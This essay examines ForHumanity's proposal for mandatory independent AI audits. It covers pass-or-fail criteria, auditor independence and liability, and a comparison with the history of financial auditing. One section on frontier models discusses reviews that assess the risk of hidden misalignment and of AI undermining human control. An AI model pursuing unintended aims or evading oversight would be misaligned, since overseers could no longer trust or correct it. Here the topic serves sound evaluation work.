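# Ryan Carrier's "Infrastructure of Trust" and the Case for Mandatory AI Audits

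## Ryan Carrier, ForHumanity and the case for auditing AI

Ryan Carrier is a former financier who argues that artificial intelligence should face the same kind of yearly outside audit as company accounts. In 2016 he founded ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes rules for such audits and trains people to carry them out. He calls his proposed system Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS). It is meant to build what he calls an "infrastructure of trust": the published rules, trained auditors, independence, liability and oversight that let the public rely on a company's claims about its AI without checking them.

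Carrier worked in finance for 25 years. ForHumanity's *Ryan Carrier*, the biography on the organisation's website, lists jobs at Standard & Poor's, the International Finance Corporation and the bank Macquarie, and then Nautical Capital, his own hedge fund, which used AI algorithms to manage money. In Pondering AI's *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, a podcast interview, he said he survived the fund but did not thrive at it. He was winding it up in 2016, a year he associates with the political data firm Cambridge Analytica and with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned racist within a day. He says finance does everything in the context of risk management, while technology companies moved fast and broke things. His sons were four and six, and he got scared when he imagined their future if technology companies kept working that way. He started ForHumanity as a charity with a mission statement but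 no money or plan. Its mission covers only the downside risks of AI, because he thought the people promoting AI were already attending to the benefits.

Volunteers do most of ForHumanity's work. They draft and criticise audit criteria online, and a smaller group of them, the Fellows, runs projects and elects most of the board. ForHumanity licenses the criteria to auditors and consultants. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026), a draft of 20 January 2026 on software for hiring and managing staff, gives the latest membership figure as more than 3,100 contributors from over 98 countries. There were about 200 in early 2021. These are people who signed up, which takes little more than an email address and agreement to a code of conduct, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people write criteria. ForHumanity's counts have also been inconsistent. *Comments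 of ForHumanity In the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues, 2021), a filing to the US standards agency NIST, puts the membership at over 400, over 450 and over 500 on different pages.

### What counts as an audit

The word "audit" has a narrower meaning in accounting than in everyday speech, where it can mean any close inspection. Once a year, an outside firm compares a company's accounts with rules that neither the firm nor the company wrote, and signs a public statement on whether the accounts comply. Investors and lenders who will never see the books rely on that statement.

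Carrier and Brown (2021), in *Taxonomy*, complained that people working on AI ethics used the word "audit" for much looser services. Shea Brown runs the firm BABL AI and is a ForHumanity Fellow. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants' CVs, for example, can test the software itself, with no obligation to tell outsiders what faults its staff find. It can hire a consultant to help it improve. It can commission an assessment, in which an outside expert examines the software, often using their own method, and tells the company privately what to fix. Or it can submit to an audit, in which an outsider checks the software against published rules, offers no advice, and reports publicly whether the company complies.

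Audits differ from consulting and assessment mainly in whom the work is for. Consulting and assessment involve only the expert and the company, and the expert serves the company. An audit also involves the people who will rely on the result, often the public at large. Because an auditor works for the public, Carrier and Brown also require certified staff, rules from a third party, independence from the company and liability for a false statement. Many companies also have internal auditors, employees who measure the firm against a fixed benchmark. Carrier and Brown accept them as independent in a professional sense, but these auditors make their recommendations to the board or to officers of the company.

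Carrier and Brown concluded in February 2021 that, by this standard, most of the "AI audits" then on the market were assessments or consulting at best. Reid Blackman recalls in *How Do We Audit AI?*, an episode of his podcast on ethics and technology, that Carrier told him to stop using "audit" for Blackman's own work.

### Eight elements of trust

Carrier set out his idea of trust in *Auditing AI and Autonomous Systems; Building an Infrastructure of Trust*, an essay on the website of Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a professional society for computer scientists. The magazine's copy is undated, but ForHumanity posted its own copy, *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems* (2021), on 1 February 2021.

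The essay names eight things that lead people to trust: predictability, transparency, understanding, control, security, fairness, equity and morality. Their importance depends on the situation. A driver on a shared road cares most that other drivers are predictable, while someone handing over money may care more about fairness. Carrier then asks what each element means for the auditor, the audited company and society in a financial audit, and does the same for AI.

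Audits are predictable because the auditor examines the company every year in nearly the same way. The company knows what to expect, so it can build its systems to meet the rules from the start, which Carrier calls compliance by design. The public learns what "compliant" means and can compare results over long periods. Carrier concedes that the rules for AI will need regular revision because the technology moves faster than tax law or accounting, and he would give companies a reasonable time to adapt. Each revision makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones, and therefore less useful.

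Security works differently for each party. The auditor's contract entitles it to demand whatever information it needs. The company reveals its secrets only to the auditor, so competitors don't see them, as they would if the law made the company publish everything. Society protects itself by setting the rules, and gains most when those rules turn existing law into requirements that companies must meet in advance.

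The essay cites no research on trust. Carrier looked for cases in which people do trust and listed what he thought they had in common. The list is plausible and useful as a starting point for designing an institution, but Carrier gives no reason to think that these eight elements are the right ones or that an arrangement with all of them would win anyone's trust.

### The argument in six steps

Carrier has made his case piece by piece, in essays, filings and interviews. Put in order, it runs like this:

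1. Law acts mostly after harm has happened.
2. Experts can turn legal duties into rules that an outsider can check.
3. People complete compliance work when they know that an outsider will check it.
4. An independent auditor, liable for false statements, can do this checking on everyone's behalf.
5. Audits repeated across most companies give the public good reason to trust AI.
6. The law should therefore require audits.

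The first five are largely claims of fact, and evidence could count for or against them. The sixth is a recommendation.

Carrier calls ordinary law "reactive". In a footnote to his essay for Communications of the ACM, he says that laws deter and punish but do not stop people from being hurt. He calls a compulsory audit "proactive" because the company has to comply before anything goes wrong. His example in the Pondering AI interview was the $1.4 billion that Meta paid Texas over its handling of biometric data. He was certain that obeying the law would have cost far less, perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much, but did not estimate the actual cost. He was most bothered that people in business could dismiss such sums as a cost of doing business.

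This claim is too broad as a general statement about law. Laws that deter prevent some harm, and Carrier's own favourite comparisons are with aircraft and medicines, where the rules apply before harm occurs. Manufacturers must test aircraft before the aircraft fly, and drug makers must disclose side effects in advertisements. Neither rule requires a private auditor. The claim fits the software industry better, and a researcher could test it there by counting how often regulators step in before a product causes harm.

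Carrier told Pondering AI that an audit should come as soon as a company starts to deploy a tool. By then the company has already chosen its data and built its model, so most of the audit's preventive effect has to come from the company expecting it during the months or years of design.

An auditor can check a legal duty only after someone has turned it into a precise rule. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* describes the organisation's rules as a way to codify law and establish best practice, and by early 2021 its volunteers had written more than 3,400 lines of them. Carrier and Brown give the simple example of a rule that all employees must complete a certain course. Whether they all did is a matter of fact, and the company can still choose to teach the course online or in a classroom. Other duties are harder to make precise. Carrier pointed out in the podcast that no law specifies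 how far a model's behaviour may drift before it no longer serves the purpose for which a customer bought it. He would have the company's ethics committee set the limit. An auditor could then confirm that the limit exists and that the company keeps to it, but would find it harder to confirm that the limit is a good one. A fair test of whether the rules are precise enough would be to give two auditors the same rules and evidence and see how often they reach the same verdict.

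Carrier supports his claim about behaviour with a classroom analogy. He told Pondering AI that people mean well and do things properly until they get distracted or busy, or until the boss wants the job done by next week. They behave differently, he argues, when a third party, such as a teacher or an auditor, will check whether they finished. The analogy is familiar, but it is not evidence. The claim is the most testable of the six, since researchers could compare companies that expect an audit with similar ones that do not, and see which had done the work.

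The analogy also assumes a pupil who is willing but overstretched, while Carrier describes the technology industry more harshly. He and colleagues told NIST that many sellers of AI "aggressively avoid regulation, oversight and accountability", and in the podcast he described a culture that fiercely fights regulation. A company like that might study the published rules for ways around them. Carrier acknowledges this in the essay, writing that fraud will always defeat a transparent system because clear rules also show bad actors how to beat them. He designs his system for companies that want to comply and leaves the others to the law, punishment and the market. His argument is therefore weaker for the companies that people may have most reason to fear than for the careless middle of the industry.

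Nobody can inspect every system that ranks their CV or sets their pay, so the auditor's verdict serves, in the essay's word, as "shorthand" for the checking that people would otherwise have to do themselves. This requires enough people who can do the job. In an interview with the AI Data & Analytics Network, Carrier said that more than 1,600 people had joined ForHumanity's training centre, but joining a course does not by itself equip someone to examine an advanced model. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, the journalist Veronica Irwin (2026) reported in November that support for outside auditing of the leading AI companies was growing, but that too few people had the skills to do it and training them may take longer than many realise. The shortage is most serious for the strongest forms of oversight, such as a Massachusetts proposal that would give outside bodies advance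 access to models.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Carrier told SwissCognitive, in another interview, that an infrastructure of trust will exist once most companies worldwide go through these audits. A single certificate helps one company's customers, but thousands based on the same rules would let people rely on a whole market. Such an infrastructure might produce trust, which is an attitude people hold towards a system or company, or trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system or company itself. More trust doesn't help a job applicant if the software that ranks applicants is faulty. Data & Society's anthology *Trust Issues* (2025) observes that public discussion often treats trust as a good that can increase or run down, when the concept is more complicated.

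Carrier's eight elements mostly describe attitudes. He defines predictability, fairness, equity and morality as beliefs or perceptions, control partly as a "sense of being in-charge", and understanding as knowing enough to feel comfortable. Only transparency (access to information) and security (protection from harm) are clearly independent of how anyone feels. An audit could therefore provide most of the elements without changing the AI. For example, the maker of the CV software could set a high limit on errors, document it and stay within it. The company would pass the audit and applicants would feel reassured, but the software would keep rejecting the same good candidates.

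Carrier's host on Pondering AI quoted Rumman Chowdhury, who has organised public tests of AI systems, as warning that weak evaluation methods create a "false hope of remedy", leading people to believe that someone has dealt with a problem when nobody has. Carrier agreed, and blamed a lack of rigour in data quality, bias mitigation and the validity of what developers measure. He then discussed the value of independence, which stops a company from marking its own work. However, an independent auditor who applies a poor test will still get unreliable results.

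Another of his proposals addresses the worry more directly. He wants companies to disclose residual risk, the risk that remains after they have taken precautions, in plain language and at the moment of use, much as American drug advertisements list side effects. Such warnings lower people's trust in a system where that trust would be a mistake. He suggested that ChatGPT's makers should have told users from the start that it invents sources and that nobody should rely on it for legal briefs or diagnoses.

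Surveys can show whether people trust audited systems more, but only records of errors and harm can show whether those systems deserve that trust. The 2021 essay provides neither kind of evidence, so it doesn't establish whether audits produce justified trust.

### From a useful practice to a legal duty

ForHumanity has wanted AI audits to be mandatory since at least 2021, when Carrier (2021) called for their "creation and mandate" in *Infrastructure of Trust for AI*. Its current position, set out in *Independent Audit of AI systems*, is that regular, mandatory audits are one of the conditions for public trust. Carrier's comments about disclosure suggest a good reason for compulsion. He said that companies that treat their users fairly will gladly disclose their terms to show them off, while companies that don't will keep quiet. If audits work the same way, a voluntary system would mostly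 examine the firms that need it least.

Even so, the recommendation depends not only on the facts but also on a judgement that the benefits are worth the cost and that audits do better than alternatives such as official testing before release or easier lawsuits for people who suffer harm. The essay asserts that the fees will not outweigh the economic benefit of compliance but gives no figures. On the alternatives, Carrier told Pondering AI that companies change their behaviour in response to legislation, lawsuits and customers' demands. He called customers' demands the most robust of the three, which is odd given that he wants the law to make audits compulsory.

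## How the audit is meant to work: pass-or-fail rules and independent auditors

Carrier tries to make the auditor trustworthy by dividing the work, so that whoever helps a company comply does not also judge whether it has complied. In his May 2021 guide, he names six roles, most of them borrowed from financial audit.

| Role | Main task | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Examines the company and issues or refuses the certificate | Gives no advice to the companies it audits, and is liable for false statements of compliance |
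| Pre-audit service provider | Helps a company prepare, in private | Cannot promise a pass, and may not audit that client |
| Audited company | Shows the auditor its systems and maintains risk and ethics committees | Bears the blame for any system it fails to disclose |
| Criteria writer (ForHumanity) | Writes the rules, and trains and certifies individual auditors | Must stay independent of auditors, consultants and audited companies |
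| Accreditation service | Checks that audit firms have the skills and staff for the job | Acts under government appointment |
| Government | Makes and enforces the law, and accepts or rejects the criteria | Answers to voters |

The auditor is a firm, which ForHumanity now usually calls a certification body. The audited company is called the auditee. Carrier describes the auditor's contract as having three parties, the auditor, the auditee and the public, although the public does not sign it.

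### From contract to certificate

ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5*, which carries a 2021–23 copyright notice and appears to be the latest public version, describes the procedure. Suppose a company wants a certificate for software that ranks job applicants' CVs. It first agrees with a certification body on what the audit will cover. The company draws a diagram of where personal data enters the system, where it goes and where it leaves, and justifies anything it wants to leave out. This gives the company considerable influence over its own audit. The main protection is a rule that the description must not mislead the people whose data the system uses.

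The certification body then writes a plan listing the evidence it expects and the tests it will run. At an opening meeting the two sides confirm the scope, who will take part, and the firm's authority and impartiality. For each rule, the criteria name the kind of evidence that will do:

- a signed contract
- past correspondence
- an internal log, register or database
- a detailed internal procedure manual (a high-level policy is not enough)
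- a public document
- physical testing

Physical testing includes studying records of past events, watching staff carry out a task, and running technical checks. An auditor might inspect network traffic to confirm that it is encrypted, or ask the company to restore its data from a backup. The certification body may substitute a more demanding kind of evidence but not a weaker one.

At a closing meeting, the auditing firm presents its report and issues either a certificate or a letter of non-compliance. The report records the software versions inspected, the dates and any departures from the plan, and lists the deficiencies if the company has failed. The firm keeps a copy for seven years. A certificate lasts 12 months, but a takeover, a complaint or a regulator's intervention can force a new audit sooner. The firm can also issue a warning with a deadline, or withdraw the certificate, if the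 company stops monitoring its system or breaks limits it has set for itself.

Under the January 2026 draft on hiring software, a company can get a certificate for such a tool only if it also passes either ForHumanity's general AI governance scheme or ForHumanity's scheme for the EU AI Act.

### Licence, accreditation and personal certification

The firm needs a licence from ForHumanity to do any of this work for money. The licence is a private contract to use the criteria, which consultants, software makers and teachers can also obtain. Accreditation comes from a national body, such as UKAS in Britain, which judges whether the firm is competent and impartial. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, has published requirements for firms that certify AI management systems under its own standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but meeting them would not entitle a firm to issue ForHumanity's certificates.

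Individuals can qualify as a ForHumanity Certified Auditor (FHCA). Candidates take an introductory course, ForHumanity's *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS)*, and at least one course on a particular law or subject. Each recorded lecture is followed by a quiz, typically of ten questions, for which the manual sets a pass mark of 70%. Candidates then sit a supervised closed-book exam. ForHumanity says it can imagine requiring degrees and apprenticeships as the field develops. For now, someone can qualify without having worked on an audit, and so with little preparation for judging whether a company's evidence is good enough.

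### Why the rules are pass or fail

A binary criterion is a rule with only two possible results, compliant or non-compliant. In *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation*, Carrier (2019) defined "auditable" this way, so ForHumanity would leave out of the audit any rule it could not write in binary form. He expected many grey areas. ForHumanity would try to split each one into yes-or-no parts or, failing that, require the company to disclose what it does, since an auditor can check whether a disclosure exists. The public could then at least "choose which shade of gray they prefer".

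For example, an auditor can check whether the company behind a CV-ranking tool compared its results for men and women, whether a committee reviewed the comparison, and whether the company published it. Each of these questions has a yes-or-no answer, while the broader question of whether the tool is fair has no simple one. Rules of this kind make audits predictable, as Carrier wants, and leave auditors less room to give way to a client.

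The pass-or-fail rules still require judgement. A company must satisfy each requirement "sufficiently", and the certification body decides what is sufficient at its sole discretion. ForHumanity supplies non-binding templates and suggested thresholds. Companies that pass can also carry different levels of risk. For example, a small company may give a committee's duties to a single senior officer and still earn the certificate, although the report must note that this is riskier.

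The manual's criteria use three verbs, which make different demands:

- **SHALL** marks a requirement. The company has to meet it, usually because the law demands it or because people need the protection.
- **SHOULD** marks a recommendation. The company can follow it, or it can document the risk of not following it and why it found that risk tolerable.
- **MAY** marks a free choice. The company documents what it chose, with the pros and cons.

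A company that follows a SHOULD and a company that rejects it can therefore both be compliant. ForHumanity asks for minutes of the debate, a record of the trade-offs and the residual risk the company accepted, and proof that it carried out its decision. But someone who sees only the two companies' certificates cannot tell which company took the precaution. The more a scheme relies on SHOULD and MAY, the less anyone can learn from its certificate about how certified companies behave.

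### An illustration: how much may a hiring tool drift?

Two imaginary companies sell tools that rank CVs. Each tool keeps learning from new data after it is sold, so its behaviour may drift from what the customer agreed to buy. Every month, each company runs the same 1,000 CVs through its tool and counts those it once shortlisted but now rejects, or the reverse. The first company's ethics committee sets the limit for these changes at 5%, or 50 CVs, while the second company's committee sets it at 30%, or 300 CVs. Both committees document their reasons, and both companies keep monthly records and have a plan to pause the tool if it exceeds the limit.

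Both could probably pass under the manual, because neither it nor the 2026 draft on hiring software sets a maximum for drift. An auditor who thought 30% absurd could call the company's reasoning insufficient, or object on legal grounds if most of the rejected candidates came from one ethnic group. The manual also lets a certification body withdraw a certificate when a system drifts from its purpose. All of these depend on the auditor's discretion or on further facts, so a 30% limit would not fail automatically.

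Suppose both tools drift by 12%. The first company has exceeded its limit and must act or risk losing its certificate. The second is still within its own limit, although its tool's decisions have changed for just as many CVs. Because a stricter limit puts a company's certificate at greater risk, every company has a reason to set a loose one.

This supports the objection that the audit certifies procedure rather than outcomes. ForHumanity describes its work as adapting financial audits into "process audits", and the manual's examples of physical testing concern backups, encryption and the handling of data requests. None of these tests measures whether a tool picks suitable candidates. The objection can be taken too far, because ForHumanity requires work to reduce bias when a system uses protected characteristics, and an auditor can test whether a promised warning appears on the screen. Good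 procedure should also catch many careless mistakes, but an applicant cannot judge from the certificate alone whether the software is any good.

Carrier replies that this is how it should be. He told Pondering AI that every company has the right to its own "shared moral framework", its written values, as long as it obeys the law. The ethics committee's job is to advise on those values. He criticised members of Axon's ethics board who resigned over a plan to put Tasers on drones. He thinks they should have stayed to explain what the change would mean for staff and customers, and that anyone who still could not accept it should then have left quietly.

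ForHumanity defers to governments in the same way. It supports gender equality, but its manual allows criteria to omit that principle in countries that do not hold it.

This restraint has a good democratic reason behind it. Nobody elected ForHumanity, and if a private charity fixed the acceptable level of drift for a whole industry, it would be making law. But no law limits drift, so the company chooses its own standard. Disclosure would help an employer, who could compare 5% with 30% and buy the better tool. It would do much less for applicants, who don't choose the software that ranks them. For them, the reply works only where legislators have already set a minimum standard.

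### Can a pass-or-fail audit judge frontier AI?

The risk that one of the most advanced AI models will cause a catastrophe is much harder to measure than drift in a hiring tool, which can be expressed as a number. Companies and reviewers describe this risk in degrees of confidence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does so in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. For example, it calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not discovered. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

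METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A pass-or-fail result would hide either these doubts or the reviewers' agreement with the conclusion.

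Under Carrier's 2019 rule, ForHumanity could split the question into parts. An auditor could check whether Anthropic ran the tests it described and whether its monitoring covered the uses it listed. Those checks would be valuable, because examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A disclosure rule could also require the company to publish its estimate of the remaining risk. But passing every check would not establish that the risk is low. The same rule excludes any question that nobody can split into auditable parts, so the audit would leave out the most important question about these models.

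Some of METR's other findings come closer to a yes or no. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its argument about the risks of AI automating research and development. But even a fixed threshold may not produce a clear answer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but found it "plausible" that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

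Cotra (2026), writing about AI companies in general in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of "auditing" was ahead of the science. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Binary audits are better suited to duties that people already know how to check. For frontier models, they could confirm some of the facts behind a judgement about risk, but someone would still have to make that judgement.

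### Independence and liability

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's October review, although it made no redactions. ForHumanity's rules give the audited company no such control over the verdict, but they are weaker on publishing the result. In 2019 Carrier promised a public "failure" for any company that did not fix its shortcomings in time. Under the manual, however, the public version of the report depends on local law. Where the law requires no disclosure, a company can apparently keep a letter of non-compliance private, so the public would see only the passes.

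An auditor who wrongly declares a company compliant is liable, while a consultant who helped the company prepare is not. This gives the auditor a reason to refuse to certify a company whose compliance is doubtful, even when that company is paying. The manual does not specify who could sue, for how much, or what the auditor must have done wrong. The liability covers only what the auditor asserted. An auditor who correctly stated that the second company in the example stayed within its 30% limit would not be liable for that statement, no matter how many good candidates the tool rejected.

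ForHumanity also has a code for individual auditors, the *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics*, which Bucheli wrote with the ethics committee he chaired. The code puts false or misleading statements of compliance at the top of a list of misconduct, above bribery. It also forbids fees that depend on a favourable verdict and requires auditors to report pressure from clients.

A firm may sell both advice and audits, but not to the same client within 12 months. Carrier compares breaking this rule to grading your own homework. ForHumanity draws on America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act for its idea of independence. The time limit weakens the rule, because a firm could help design a company's controls, wait a year and then audit them, even though many would still be its own work. The 2021 guide simply bars a consultant from auditing its client.

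Under the anti-collusion rule, consultants and auditors may not "regularly guide clients to each other excessively", because firms that get too comfortable with each other might stop checking carefully. ForHumanity does not define "regularly" or "excessively", so its own rule probably would not qualify as a binary criterion. The code's ban on paying referral fees is much easier to enforce.

### Who checks ForHumanity?

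Carrier carefully separates the auditor from the consultant, but he gives ForHumanity several jobs. It writes the criteria, charges for certifying the people who apply them, licenses their firms and can inspect their working papers. If an auditor or auditee thinks a rule needs changing or suspending, they can appeal to ForHumanity's executive director, who is Carrier. He may consult a small committee of ForHumanity Fellows. One of the three tests for an appeal is what best helps the certification body reduce its own risk, which is an odd consideration for a body that acts for the public.

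ForHumanity also has a financial interest. In 2019 Carrier contrasted it with credit rating agencies, which take money from the companies they rate, and said that donations and licences would fund ForHumanity. But he planned to license a seal of approval to companies that passed, so more passes could have meant more income. Under the later manual, auditors and other licensees owe fees when they receive revenue from work that uses the criteria. This removes the direct link between passes and income, but ForHumanity still gains when more companies buy audits. Very strict rules could reduce demand for audits, while a law that made them compulsory would increase it.

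The scheme has safeguards against conflicts of interest. ForHumanity is a non-profit with no shareholders, though it still needs money to operate. Its licence terms are uniform and non-negotiable, so a large audit firm cannot bargain for special treatment, but they do not reduce ForHumanity's financial interest in the total volume of business. Nobody with a conflict of interest may take part in an appeal, and the accreditation service is supposed to review ForHumanity as well as the auditors.

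Government approval of the criteria is the most important protection, because once a regulator has approved a set of rules, only the regulator, not ForHumanity, can change them. But ForHumanity does not insist on approval. Its 2026 draft treats market adoption as an alternative basis for the rules, in which case ForHumanity decides when changes take effect and still hears the appeals. An appeals panel that ForHumanity neither appointed nor paid would be a fairly cheap improvement.

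## Does the comparison with financial audit hold?

Carrier bases his confidence in AI audits on what he says happened in accounting. In an interview with Brunner for SwissCognitive, he said that the accounting industry agreed on a set of rules in 1973, which lawmakers could then require companies to follow. He said the world now accepts 99.9% of company figures without question. He felt certain this would work again because "We have done this before".

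The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules, was founded in 1973. Carrier's account of what came next varies. In the SwissCognitive interview, he said that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mandated annual audits for all publicly traded companies in 1975. ForHumanity's audit manual says that the accounting rules became mandatory that year. On Pondering AI, he said that companies adopted the rules voluntarily between 1973 and 1975, before the SEC began to require annual and quarterly reports. In all three versions, voluntary agreement comes before law, which is the path he expects AI to follow, but none of them matches the historical record.

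### Audits first, then the law, then the rules

American companies hired auditors long before they were required to. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) searched the annual reports of 1,528 public companies up to 1940 for auditors' statements. Fewer than 30% of companies had an auditor in 1900, and about 80% had one in 1933. The economist George Benston had earlier found that auditors examined 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926 and 94% in 1934. In April 1932, the exchange began asking newly listed companies to commit to yearly audits.

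After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required audited accounts from companies selling new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and allowed it to require audits of annual reports, which it was doing by that December. Congress nearly gave the work to government auditors. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) describes how Colonel Carter, who led New York's accountants, persuaded a Senate committee not to. When a senator asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." He also had to tell the committee twice that 85% of companies on the exchange already had independent audits.

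An authoritative set of accounting rules came last. In 1938 the SEC said it would presume accounts to be misleading if they followed practices without "substantial authoritative support". Two successive committees of the accountants' professional body then wrote the rules until FASB took over in 1973, when audits had been compulsory for nearly forty years. That December, the SEC's *Statement of Policy on the Establishment and Improvement of Accounting Principles* (1973) continued the existing policy and treated FASB's rules as having the necessary support. The earlier committees' rules stayed in force until FASB changed them.

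### What the corrected order teaches

Carrier is right that companies had their accounts audited voluntarily before the law required it, and the practice had spread much further by then than his dates suggest. But it spread because companies wanted money from outside investors, who could refuse to invest if they distrusted the accounts. The exchange could also refuse to list a company. People rejected by a hiring tool have no such leverage over its maker. Employers who buy the tool have some, and Carrier told Pondering AI that buyers have started asking sellers about bias, data protection and explanations. This is the closest AI equivalent to the pressure from investors, but it protects employers before it protects applicants.

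His other lesson, that an industry must agree on its rules before the law can require them, does not follow from this history. Congress required audits while the rules were still thin. Wiesen reports that Robert Healy, an early SEC commissioner, later recalled the difficulty "even of finding a definition for the word 'audit'". The thin rules did harm. When a large fraud at the drugs company McKesson & Robbins came to light in 1938, the SEC found that the profession recommended checking a company's stock in person and writing to its debtors, but did not require either. A legislature could likewise mandate AI audits before the methods are mature, but the audits might miss basic things for several years.

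It is also unclear how much the mandate achieved. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that it raised the share of audited companies by at most eight percentage points. Compared with companies that already had auditors, those newly forced to hire them saw no significant change in market value or in how easily investors could trade their shares. The researchers caution that the law reached some large companies whose audits may have helped the whole market. Evidence from a later reform is more favorable to mandates. In 1964 Congress extended disclosure duties, including audited accounts, to many companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Research published by the Cato Institute found that shareholders in the companies newly subject to all the duties gained between 11.5% and 22.1% relative to similar companies on the exchanges. But audits were only one of those duties, so the gain cannot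 be credited to them alone.

The 1930s also complicate Carrier's reliance on liability. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about auditors who had missed inflated debts in a client's books, a New York court opened auditors to claims from outsiders for gross negligence. The 1933 act went further. The leading firms responded partly by promising less. They replaced "we certify" with "in our opinion", and they moved from vouching for a company's financial position to judging whether its accounts followed accepted principles. Part of this was ordinary standardisation, but Bourveau and colleagues also see a push to lower expectations. An AI auditor who is liable for false assurance could likewise check harder or certify only what is easy to check, such as whether a committee met.

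### Enron and the repair

Enron, an American energy company, claimed revenue of nearly $101 billion for 2000 and collapsed the following year. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms. In his essay for Communications of the ACM, Carrier treats the case as a failure of auditor independence. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting in 2000. Andersen helped Enron build unusual deals that made the company look more valuable, then approved the accounts that included them. Carrier writes that Enron didn't have to prove anything to Andersen, because Andersen had often put the proof together itself.

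Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and Carrier considers the fault "now rectified". He paraphrases the act as barring a firm from ever both auditing and advising the same client, but it bans only certain services, such as bookkeeping. An auditor can still sell a client others, including tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves. Companies also still pay their own auditors. Even without the consulting, Andersen would have had a reason to keep Enron happy, because the audit brought in $25 million a year.

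Carrier's paraphrase also omits the part of Sarbanes-Oxley that matters most for his own plan, the creation of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. The board ended the profession's long period of self-regulation, because Congress had concluded that auditors' consciences were not enough. Anyone who models AI audits on the modern financial audit should also include a body to inspect the auditors.

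### Was Enron an outlier?

Carrier calls Enron "an outlier of the most extreme kind" and contrasts it with "the 99.99% of regular audits". He gives no source for the figure. He is right that most audits uncover no disaster, but an audit may find nothing either because there was nothing to find or because the auditor missed a problem.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen's collapse forced its clients to find new auditors and drew unusual scrutiny to their books. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud found among them must also have existed, undetected, at other companies. By comparing the two groups, the economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10% of large American public companies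 commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were typical, which the economists tested but could not prove. It also uses frauds from around the time of the collapse, before Sarbanes-Oxley could have had much effect. On the other hand, even the intense scrutiny of 2002 probably missed some frauds, which would make the true rate higher. Many of these cases were far smaller than Enron, and securities fraud covers more than false accounts, so 10% is not the share of audits that failed. But it is hard to reconcile with only one audit in 10,000 going wrong, and Enron was unusual mainly for its size.

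Official inspections provide similar evidence. The oversight board reported that in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate was 46% the year before, and 20% for the four largest firms in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they seem risky, so these rates overstate the problem across all audits, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. Even so, the rates show that trained, licensed and liable auditors often fall short of their own standards, although the profession has had ninety years of practice.

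This weakens one of Carrier's favourite points. He hopes that by 2030 people will trust AI systems as they trust audited accounts, where "we don't even question the quality of the numbers". People's willingness to trust the numbers doesn't show that the numbers deserve it, and they are as good as they are partly because inspectors, short sellers and journalists do question them. Carrier half recognises this when he notes that sophisticated investors and analysts eventually called out Enron.

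### What is an audit worth against bad actors?

Carrier concedes that fraud will always beat his system, although he expects disclosure and well-designed incentives to deter most bad actors. He therefore claims only that audits would be much better than the "unregulated free for all" he saw in 2021.

How much audits would help depends on which companies cause the harm. In a hypothetical industry of 100 companies, 90 are careless and cause one unit of harm a year each, while ten are evasive and cause 20 units each. Audits that halve the harm from the careless companies but have no effect on the evasive ones would reduce the total from 290 units to 245, or by about 16%. If the evasive companies caused only two units each, the same audits would reduce the total by about 41%. Carrier does not estimate which case is closer to the AI industry.

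Being unwilling to be audited is different from being dishonest, though, and compulsory audits can help with unwillingness. Kreuger & Toll, an international conglomerate that went bankrupt in 1932, ran a pyramid scheme and resisted audits. While audits were optional, it could resist them and still attract investors. Once every comparable company must be audited, a refusal is a warning. This is a better argument for compulsion than the one Carrier draws from 1973, because it does not require the auditor to outwit a fraudster.

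Dishonest companies that accept an audit remain a problem. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, a study of the firms that check AI for legal compliance, gives the example of Poly Implant Prothèse. This French company used industrial silicone in its breast implants while TÜV Rheinland, the certifier it had chosen, was responsible for checking its compliance with European rules. Strict product liability does not apply to certifiers, because they do not make the product. Langenbucher uses the litigation that followed to show how hard it is for injured outsiders to hold certifiers liable on other legal grounds. Carrier's claim that auditors have "everything to lose" from a false statement is true only if someone can sue them and win.

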